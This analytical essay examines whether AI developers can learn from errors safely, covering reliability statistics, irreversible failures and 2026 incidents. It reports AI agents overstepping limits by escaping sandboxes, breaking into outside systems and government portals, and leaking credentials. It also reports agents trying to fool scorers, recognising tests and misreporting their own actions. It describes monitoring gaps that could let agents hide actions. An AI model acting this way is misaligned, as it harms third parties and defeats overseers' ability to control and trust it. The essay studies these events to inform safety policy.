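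AI performance on cyberattack tests has improved faster than the overall trend. In May, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported results ahead of the earlier pace. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* describes the institute's September test of an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on software suppliers outside the permitted targets, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

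This result reflects both ability and willingness, since a model needs both to carry out the attack. The combination matters more for safety than either part. If harm grew in proportion, g would be about 4.6, and a developer would have to correct at least 78% of errors in each generation to keep expected harm from rising.

The evidence on long tasks is less clear. Barak relied on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, which he took to be quadrupling every year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and the UK institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure. AI would progress from tasks that take a person one working day to tasks that take a working year in about four years at Barak's rate, and in less than three at the institute's. METR considers its measurements unreliable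 above 16 hours, so nobody can now tell from them whether progress is still smooth.

### Small steps and the time to learn

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI could always work this way, because some systems might differ greatly from their predecessors. He was unconvinced by the company's suggestion that each system's effects would be similar to the last one's.

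Companies now release models often, which meets half of Trager's condition. Anthropic, for example, released Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 between February and July 2026. But frequent releases don't guarantee small changes in behaviour. In Anthropic's simulated security exercise, Mythos 5 did far worse than both Opus 4.8 before it and Opus 5 after it, which capability alone can't explain. A change in training, such as dropping the exercises on impossible tasks, can matter more than a gain in ability, and you can't see it from the version number.

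Trager's two conditions also conflict when research speeds up. The size of a step is the pace of progress multiplied by the time between releases. If METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve about 1.9 times as fast as before, the company can either release 1.9 times as often, which keeps its steps the same size but leaves about half as long to learn from each model, or keep its schedule and take steps nearly twice as large.

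Barak imagines a company that takes eight months to train one model, four for the next and two for the one after, with each model designing its successor. If the pattern continues, all the generations together take no more than 16 months, however many there are. He uses the example to show that even runaway improvement would take a while, and he doubts that it is under way. Gains in efficiency mostly depend on new chips and data centres, which take time to build, and he expects AI help to keep the present pace going. If he is wrong and development speeds up as in his example, the fourth generation would take one month, less than the six weeks between Anthropic's first and second investigations of its cyber incidents.

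AI could also speed up safety work. Christiano expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will greatly speed up alignment research as well. The experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this for faults that already have tests. However, some errors surface only after customers have used a product for a long time, and AI researchers can't shorten that time.

The GPT-4o error took days to notice, while the earliest of Anthropic's cyber incidents took about seven months. A developer that built a new generation every two months would have caught an error like GPT-4o's in time for its next model, but would have built three more models before it found an incident like Anthropic's.

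## Can the worst errors be survived?

A developer that finds an error seven months late can still correct it, unless the error has already done irreversible damage. The optimists' fifth premise is that no error will do such damage before developers have learned to prevent it. Aviation never had to rely on this premise, because even its worst crashes left the investigators and nearly all the world's airliners unharmed. The damage from an AI error may not be limited in this way, and a good record so far is weak evidence that it is.

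### Why a good average can hide the worst outcomes

Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors over its lifetime, of which 999 cost $1,000 each and one costs $1 billion. An auditor who examined 300 errors at random would have a 70% chance of missing the expensive one. An auditor who missed it would report an average cost of $1,000, when the average is about $1 million.

In heavy-tailed distributions, rare extreme events dominate the total risk, as Perrier (2025) explains in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*. Perrier also notes that there is little empirical data on AI risk. Several recent studies have examined the severity of AI incidents, but none can show how heavy the tail is.

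*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, of which 314 fall under system safety, failures and limitations. Each incident has 30 severity ratings, one for each of ten kinds of harm in direct, indirect and inferred form. The ratings are ordinal, meaning that they rank incidents without measuring how much worse one is than another, so they can't be used to tell whether the worst incident did ten times the harm of a typical one or ten thousand times.

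Self-driving cars provide a narrower example. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that 96% of incidents between 2014 and 2025 were rated negligible or minor, and only three were rated substantial. The number of incidents had levelled off, but their severity may have been rising. Chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about 8% of the time. The trend also depends on how severity is weighted. The paper gave each substantial incident a weight of 10, and a weight of 100 would have given those three cases far more influence.

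The heavy tail that *RiskNet* (2026) finds is in press coverage. It groups news reports into 54,386 incidents with an average of about five reports each, and a few incidents get a huge share of the coverage. A frightening but harmless error may get hundreds of reports, while an error with no visible effect, like Anthropic's exposed reasoning, may get almost none. Many harms also go unreported, so *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats counts from public databases as a lower bound for most kinds of harm. No AI incident has killed people on a mass scale, so these data can't be used to estimate how often one will.

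### What a clean record can prove

A record without disasters does put a limit on the disaster rate, and a short calculation gives that limit. If each trial has a chance p of disaster and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

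When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, or about 1% after 300 clean trials. A system with a 1% disaster rate would still get through 300 trials without a disaster about one time in 20, so 300 clean trials don't rule out that rate for certain, and they are very little evidence against a rate of 0.1%. Bounding the rate at 1% with 99% confidence takes about 460 clean trials, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6.

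For AI, the estimate depends on what counts as a trial. If each release of a major model is one trial, 30 releases without a catastrophe are still consistent with a rate as high as about 10% per release. A company might prefer to count conversations, of which there have been billions, but a trial is informative only if a disaster could have happened in it. GPT-2 could not have caused a catastrophe however badly OpenAI had trained it, so its clean record shouldn't count towards n. When the first system that could cause an unrecoverable disaster is released, n will be zero.

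*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

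Real cars will eventually kill someone, and measuring their death rate takes even longer. To estimate it to within 20%, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. By the 3/n rule, this excluded only death rates above about 230 per 100 million miles, roughly 210 times the human rate. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. A developer can therefore show that common harms are under control long before it can show the same for rare ones.

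### The limits of proving software reliable

Aircraft software engineers faced this problem decades ago. The usual requirement for a civil airliner was less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But regulators didn't apply this limit to software faults, because they had no test for it that they trusted.

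Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that a long run without failures is limited evidence of future reliability. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and watches it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 95% chance of lasting about another 53. A 50% chance of a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

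An observer could start with a well-founded belief that the program is reliable, but then most of their final confidence comes from that belief and not from the testing. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who tests a program for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance that it will run for a million must have believed it had that chance before the test began. Engineers in other fields can justify such beliefs with theory and safety margins, for example by building a part to withstand more strain than it will ever meet. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this doesn't carry over well to software, which fails on particular combinations of events and not because some load gets too high.

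They apply similar reasoning to the method used to build a system. If a method has succeeded in all n uses, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A safety method that has worked on ten models in a row would have about a 1 in 12 chance of failing on the eleventh. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the eleventh model is the same kind of thing as the first ten.

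Correcting errors as they appear also has diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Programmers find frequent faults first, and the rare ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

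A company running 1.8 million copies of an AI model accumulates 5,000 years of operation in a day. Wide release therefore exposes rare faults sooner, which supports the optimists' case when a fault does modest harm and the company can repair it. When the fault is catastrophic, wide release makes the catastrophe happen sooner.

### When the bound itself fails

These calculations assume that later use resembles the trials. If a company gives a model new tools, puts it in charge of other models or offers it to a different group of users, the model's clean record comes from conditions that no longer hold.

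Evaluation awareness also weakens the bound. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of its tests when the UK AI Security Institute asked it. If a model did the same and always behaved well in the tests it recognised, 300 clean tests would count as only about 160, and the bound would rise from 1% to 1.8%. If it recognised every test that seemed to offer a chance to do serious harm, and behaved well in those, the tests would put no limit on the rate.

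Running more tests doesn't remove this difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made it feasible to simulate very large numbers of tests, but other doubts then became more important, such as whether the test set-up and the program that judges the results can be trusted. Both doubts applied to OpenAI's ExploitGym run, where agents escaped the test set-up and tried to learn how to fool the scorer.

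Developers can estimate the risk of some rare harms before they happen. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to each query in a sample, then uses the statistics of extremes to forecast how high that chance will be for the worst of many future queries. If a share q of queries falls below some danger level, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it is 1 − qⁿ. When one query in 100,000 is that dangerous, a test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including one, but a million queries from users will almost certainly include several. The method is useful for harms that a single answer can cause, but it wasn't built to forecast what a model does over days of independent work. It also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample.

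### How small risks add up

A risk that seems tolerable once may not be tolerable when repeated. If each generation of models has an independent 1% chance of causing an unrecoverable disaster, the chance of at least one such disaster in ten generations is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If five companies each build ten generations, they run that 1% risk 50 times in total.

| Risk per generation | Chance of disaster in 10 generations | Chance of disaster in 50 generations | Clean trials needed to exclude a higher risk |
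|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | about 300 |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | about 60 |

The last column lists how many independent trials, each able to end in disaster, a developer would need to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below a given level. Nobody could run 300 such trials on a dangerous model to establish that its risk was below 1%, because if the risk were 1%, the trials would probably cause the disaster.

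The totals change a lot if the risk isn't constant. Starting from 1%, a risk that halves each generation never adds up to more than 2%, but one that doubles reaches about 28% after five generations.

The 9.6% figure applies when each generation has its own independent 1% chance of a mistake, as it does with execution errors. The 1% might instead reflect doubt about whether a safety method works at all, and the first dangerous model might show whether it does. In that case the nine later models add almost no risk, and the total stays near 1%.

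### When the correction destroys the means of correcting

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, May 4, 2026), an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), begins with the loss of NASA's Viking 1 lander. The lander had worked on Mars for six years before its battery began to degrade seriously. Its engineers had planned for mistakes by building it to accept new software by radio. On November 11, 1982, they sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing, but they never regained contact.

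The slip looks like an execution error, since an update that left the antenna software alone would presumably have worked. An ordinary slip would have disabled one function until the next update, but this one left NASA unable to send any more updates. In the formula for expected harm, c, the share of errors that a developer corrects, fell to zero.

AI developers depend on similar machinery. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within a day because it still had the previous version and controlled the computers that ran the model. A developer also needs monitors that work, staff who can stop a run, and logs that nobody has altered. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making safety monitors as independent as possible of the systems they watch. For AI, this means a model shouldn't be able to edit its own monitor, and a developer shouldn't change both in the same update.

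Yudkowsky doesn't think such precautions make a project repeatable. He compares them to an airplane's wings, which hold it up without removing its weight. His other space example is Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked slowly into the feed lines during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth reproduced those 11 months exactly.

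Yudkowsky also calls it a fallacy to infer that people can survive getting a whole project wrong just because they can survive mistakes in its parts. France lost many soldiers in 1940 without falling, and each clash was a chance to learn. But the German army came through the Ardennes forest faster than French commanders had planned for, and what they learned came too late to save the country. Similarly, an AI company may recover from every sandbox escape and bad update on the way to superintelligence and still have only one chance at the final result.

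The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that failure is likely. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that Germany's invasion was also a single attempt, and it succeeded. Another commenter compared how fast a system goes off course with how fast people can correct it in each example. On Viking, people could no longer correct the system. On Mars Observer, nobody noticed it going off course. France misjudged both speeds. Comparing these speeds is a better guide to AI than counting attempts, because developers can affect both, by slowing releases or by finding errors sooner.

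### What nobody can take back

Some AI errors can't be undone, even if the developer notices them immediately. If a company discovers a flaw in a model whose weights it has published, it can publish a repaired version, but people can keep using the old one or train it further in ways that weaken its safeguards. Publishing weights also has benefits. For example, Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the attack on its servers.

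Theft is worse in one respect, because the developer may not know that it has happened or who has the weights. The developer's usage caps, monitoring and ability to shut the model down don't work on the stolen copy. A model that copied its own weights to outside computers would be even harder to recover, since it might act to keep people from finding it. But it would need a lot of computing hardware to run, which limits where it could go and gives investigators something to look for.

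Correcting an AI system would not stop the spread of a pathogen that someone had already released with its help. If each infected person infected two others every five days, one case would lead to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection, 50 days later, and about a million in the twentieth. A delay of seven months, like the one before Anthropic found its earliest cyber incident, would cover more than 40 rounds.

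Yudkowsky argues that a hypothetical contagious virus that cured ageing would be wonderful if it worked, but that no serious engineer would release one to find out. In the comments he gives a milder example, large-scale genetic engineering that spreads through the human gene pool. Such changes need not be disastrous, but nobody could withdraw them.

An irreversible error can be minor. When a long-running OpenAI model leaked a training technique in a public contest, the company couldn't retract it, but the leak did little damage. The dangerous errors are those whose harm keeps growing after people notice it, or that disable the people and systems that would respond.

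### Would smaller disasters come first?

Optimists such as Barak reply that the worst disaster is unlikely to be the first. One reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay quoted Sam Marks's view that models may behave deceptively before they are good at it.

Whether smaller disasters come first as warnings depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. If disasters ten times as large are a tenth as common, only one in 1,000 of the disasters that kill at least 1,000 people will kill a million or more, and society would almost certainly get a warning. If they are half as common, the figure is one in eight, and the first disaster could easily be enormous. Nobody has the data to say which pattern AI will follow.

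AI disasters may also follow neither pattern. Perrier models systems in which random fluctuations push a controlling quantity past a threshold and set off a sudden, large change. Harm in such a system could go from slight to extreme with little in between. A model that waits to act until it can win would produce a similar gap.

Even if smaller disasters come first, Yudkowsky doubts that people will learn enough from them. One commenter objected that his essay contains no argument that could settle how much of what people learn from survivable failures carries over to unsurvivable ones. The criticism is fair, but the optimists haven't measured this either.

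### Capping the exposure

Developers don't have to rely on early warnings if they can limit what the worst error could do. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, never allowed engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a reactor needed better protection, its designers had to add separate safety mechanisms. If the target was one failure in 10 million demands, for instance, those mechanisms could fail in at most one of every 1,000 cases where the software failed.

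With layered safeguards, no single part has to be almost perfect, so nobody has to attempt the impossible task of proving that one is. AI developers can likewise assume that a model will sometimes misbehave, and restrict its users, tools and network access so that the result is tolerable. But the layers have to fail separately. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which different teams wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were hard for everyone. Two AI monitors trained on similar data may share blind spots for the same reason.

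A cap also has to work when the system's operators make mistakes. According to another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, at least two people had calculated, in classified reports, how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions in which one did. Officials considered the technical fix too expensive, so the manuals forbade operators from getting close to those conditions. But the control room didn't display the number operators needed to follow that rule. If this account is right, the rule made an execution error likely, and there was little to contain one.

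Caps can't limit a model whose weights have escaped. They also make a model less useful, since one with no network access can do less work, so a developer will be under pressure to loosen them as the clean record grows. By the 3/n rule, a record earned under a tight cap is no evidence about what the model would do under a loose one.

### What delay costs

Waiting for proof of safety can also lead to deaths. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, crashes killed roughly 32,000 people a year in the United States, and human error caused more than nine in ten crashes. If self-driving cars could have replaced every driver at once and cut deaths by 10%, waiting 12.5 years for the 275 million test miles would have led to about 40,000 avoidable deaths. No company could have replaced every driver at once, so the actual number would have been much lower, but those deaths would have been as irreversible as any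 caused by a faulty car. Kalra and Paddock recommend regulations that change as evidence comes in, along with new ways of testing.

The comparison is harder when the possible loss is a catastrophe. Suppose a year's delay loses benefits worth D, a disaster would do harm L, and the year's work reduces the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The delay is worthwhile if 0.005 × L is greater than D, so the disaster must be more than 200 times as bad as the delay. If the work lowers the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, the disaster must be more than 10,000 times as bad. Someone who thinks the disaster would end humanity will accept the delay in either case, while someone who expects a severe but survivable accident may not. A delay that nobody uses to reduce the risk only loses the benefits.

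Neither side can get the probabilities in this calculation from a record without failures. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that when engineers can't demonstrate a very low failure rate before a system enters service, society can decline to use the system or accept a less demanding standard, at least at first. They considered the second choice a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and warned against overstating the technical evidence to disguise that.

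## Do companies and governments act on incidents?

In 2026 AI companies mostly decided for themselves whether to act on incidents. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI twice stopped part of its research and then called off a release, and Anthropic halted some of its tests and training. Both companies were therefore willing to accept some disruption to apply a lesson, although the stoppages were short and the companies chose when to end them.

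### OpenAI's first pause

When OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that staff soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It also reports that the company stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned run for longer. Other research and work on customers' products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

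OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On August 7 it announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called this possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing its own model over such concerns.

Before the large run restarted on August 28, OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly and extended its monitoring to all RL training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing a model needs for the work. OpenAI also told staff to pause the work if the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

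OpenAI then tested whether its next model, Astra, would make the same mistake. It added tempting targets to the systems surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards in customers' versions, went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But when the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra without cyber safeguards on a different kind of attack, Astra misbehaved more than four times as often as Sol. OpenAI's test closely resembled the incident, so it was a better check of whether Astra would repeat that incident than of whether it would respect limits in general.

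OpenAI's critics thought it should already have stopped. Its rules require it to put safeguards in place while it develops a Critical model, and safety experts argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that the models that broke into Hugging Face may have qualified. OpenAI evidently disagreed, since it later named Astra as its first Critical model. Whoever was right, OpenAI itself decided whether its rules called for a pause, and it would have lost time by pausing.

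### The 30-minute rule in practice

The second pause came after a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a DNS misconfiguration on September 20. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In August the company had said it designed its new network controls so that one compromised service would not be enough to let a model out, but in September one badly configured service was enough.

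The monitors worked, but the staff response was slow. Infobae's *OpenAI frenó el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados tras un escape* (2026) reports that the alert came at 10:02, a reviewer confirmed it three minutes later, and the run stopped at 12:34. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff should have paused the run by about 10:35. The run should also have stopped automatically, and when it didn't, staff were confused about whether to stop it. This was a clear execution error, because the rule would have worked if staff had followed it.

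OpenAI then found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitors had underrated the seriousness of some of them. Some reviews had also treated an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that it had failed to get out. Airlines similarly underrate near misses that look harmless.

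OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume after confirming the fix and testing its defences further. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research systems and found previously unknown flaws. After repairs, OpenAI resumed training on October 1 without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also abandoned the model involved in the incident, even though the model's training had already penalised the behaviour.

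One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Its developers had fixed the fault in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. People who installed the latest release therefore still had the flaw months later.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from September 20, when OpenAI stopped the single run. The wider halt may have lasted only six days, since *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates that decision to September 25.

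Pauses this short don't set a company back much. Epoch's Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a complete two-week stop would put a company about 0.6 points behind. A six-month stop would put it 7.5 points behind, nearly half the gap between GPT-5 and Astra. OpenAI told the public to expect more pauses, but it has not yet faced a problem that took six months to fix.

### The release that OpenAI called off

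OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for the optimists than either pause, because the company acted on test results before customers had the model. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but in September the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model had misreported its own actions.

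Jain also said the model was less "lazy" than its predecessor, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, so OpenAI was choosing between a more persistent model and a more restrained one. Anthropic had faced a similar choice with Mythos 5 and dismissed the worse alignment scores as noise, but OpenAI took its bad scores seriously and delayed the release.

After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI kept the underlying model for further reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. On November 17, about seven weeks after the shelving, it released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use. Outside testers would need to check whether the newer model has overcome the faults, because OpenAI wrote both the standard and the tests.

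Holding back a release also does little to reduce the risks of models used inside the company, like the one most active in the Hugging Face break-in. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports on Axios' interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control, and might never be released. The companies were considering whether to keep future models in-house or stop training more advanced ones. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house doesn't eliminate its risks. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for limiting the most powerful systems until people can reliably control them. Neither company had announced a general halt by November 24.

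### Anthropic's weaker promise

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the careless one may build the dangerous system first, and the careful one loses its influence over how others behave. But companies are most tempted to cut corners when they are level with each other, which is when the new policy lets Anthropic continue. If every company adopted the same policy, none would have to stop unless one was well ahead.

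Anthropic still stopped some work. In mid-August it said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of the month it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, after finding that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. It also tightened its test environments. Exame reports that Anthropic later delayed a stage of pre-training to improve security and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access.

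Anthropic weakened its promise in February but still paused in August. The pause counts in its favour, but it covered only part of the company's work, and the company could end it at any time. A binding promise matters most when a company would prefer to break it, and neither company faced that situation in 2026.

### Similar incidents, late disclosures

An AI company could in principle learn from a competitor's escaped agents, as airlines learn from each other's accidents. But by August OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported models escaping their sandboxes. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its cyber tests, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest by Mythos 5. These incidents show that different companies were making similar mistakes, but they don't prove that companies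 ignored a warning, because some happened before anyone had published one.

Slow disclosure made it harder to learn from incidents in time. In May, an OpenAI model struggling with a mathematical proof tried to get another team's work, although a researcher had twice told it to build the proof itself. In the process, it published the researcher's login credential. Infobae reports that OpenAI's security staff cancelled the entire workforce's credentials as a precaution and that the model was out of service for two weeks. OpenAI acted quickly, but the public didn't hear about the incident until late September.

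A case in Australia took longer at every stage. On June 18 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a government health portal without permission and opened private files, but no individuals' personal data. OpenAI found the incident 54 days later, on August 11, while reviewing its models' past activity, and took another 30 days to inform the Australian government, on September 10. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

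### How to design a reporting system

Governments could require companies to report such events sooner, but the details of the requirement matter. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine industries in which mistakes can be dangerous, including aviation, nuclear power, medicines and dams. It identifies seven choices in designing a reporting system: its goal, who reports to whom, which kinds of incident count, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report.

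One framework separates four stages on the way to harm, and OpenAI's experience can illustrate them. The weakness in the sandbox was a hazard. Putting an agent to work there created a situation in which the weakness mattered. In early May an agent tried to get out and failed, which was a near miss. In July the agents attacked Hugging Face, which was a harm event. A system that accepts only harm events would have started collecting information in July, about two months too late.

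The goal of an incident reporting system affects most of the other choices about its design. A regulator may want to learn how to prevent accidents or to punish whoever caused them, and these goals conflict because a company that expects to be fined for what it reports has a reason to report less. Wei and Heim found that few systems have both goals. They suggest running a voluntary system for learning, like the FAA's, and a separate one that can lead to audits.

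They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. One study estimated that airlines, airports and others were reporting 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife to the FAA. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. For AI, attack victims are an obvious group to include. Hugging Face published its account four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. If both companies had been sending reports to the same office, someone there might have made the connection earlier.

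Existing AI databases are a poor substitute. Volunteers run most of them, and Wei and Heim found that the databases often lack the details needed to prevent a repeat. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, collects press reports automatically. One of its entries, *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), covers an event that OpenAI had announced itself. A press monitor can't include an escape that a company has kept quiet.

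### What the laws require

The European Union, California and New York have each passed laws that require AI incident reporting. New York's requirement takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | How fast | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; a voluntary code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
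| EU, high-risk uses (rules postponed to December 2027 or later) | Serious incidents | National authorities | Up to 15 days, or less for deaths and damage to critical infrastructure | No |
| California | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only in some cases of deception |
| New York | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Much as in California |

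Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches laws that protect fundamental rights. A model escaping control doesn't qualify unless it does one of these things. California's SB 53 covers any harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by a model escaping control or by the theft of its weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. This is the closest either law comes to covering near misses.

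Most of the incidents of 2026 would probably fall outside California's definition. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, but lawyers could dispute whether that was an attempt to subvert monitoring and whether it made a catastrophe materially more likely. Anthropic's exposed reasoning wouldn't count, because it resulted from a fault in training and not from anything a model did.

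The deadlines also start too late to help with errors that nobody has noticed. If California's 15-day limit had covered the Australian case, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 26, about two weeks earlier than it did. New York's limit would have required a report by August 14. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before discovery. To shorten that period, a law would have to require companies to search their records, as OpenAI and Anthropic eventually did.

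The United States has no equivalent federal duty. Wei and Heim listed several proposals in 2025, none of which had become law. Condon reports that in September 2026 President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, which could let one government warn the other about an incident. But no scheme for competing AI companies to pool their near misses, as airlines do through ASIAS, appears to have started in 2026.

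### Who could report safely, investigate and stop the work?

AI staff have less protection than pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA. SB 53 bars large developers from punishing certain safety employees who warn about catastrophic dangers, but whistleblower laws are for people who accuse their employer, and most of the useful reports in aviation come from people describing an ordinary slip. The engineer who left a grader able to read a model's reasoning needs a way to report it without starting a legal case. Companies also have reason to be cautious, because California's lawsuit against OpenAI includes numbers that, according to the attorney general, the company gave his investigators. Wei and Heim's two separate channels make sense because prosecutors should still be able to sue over serious harm.

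Independent investigation improved more during the year. METR studied the Hugging Face agents and joined Redwood Research in a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times reports that the reviewers found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. Transluce, another evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. According to Condon, OpenAI had not confirmed that detail, and the department found no sign that its site was affected.

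Outsiders therefore found things that the companies had missed or had not announced. But METR and Redwood can work inside a company only if it lets them in. The NTSB doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash, and the FAA must at least respond to its recommendations. No agency has a similar duty to respond to METR. A company could end the arrangement after a critical review, although that would look bad, and a company with more to hide never has to start one.

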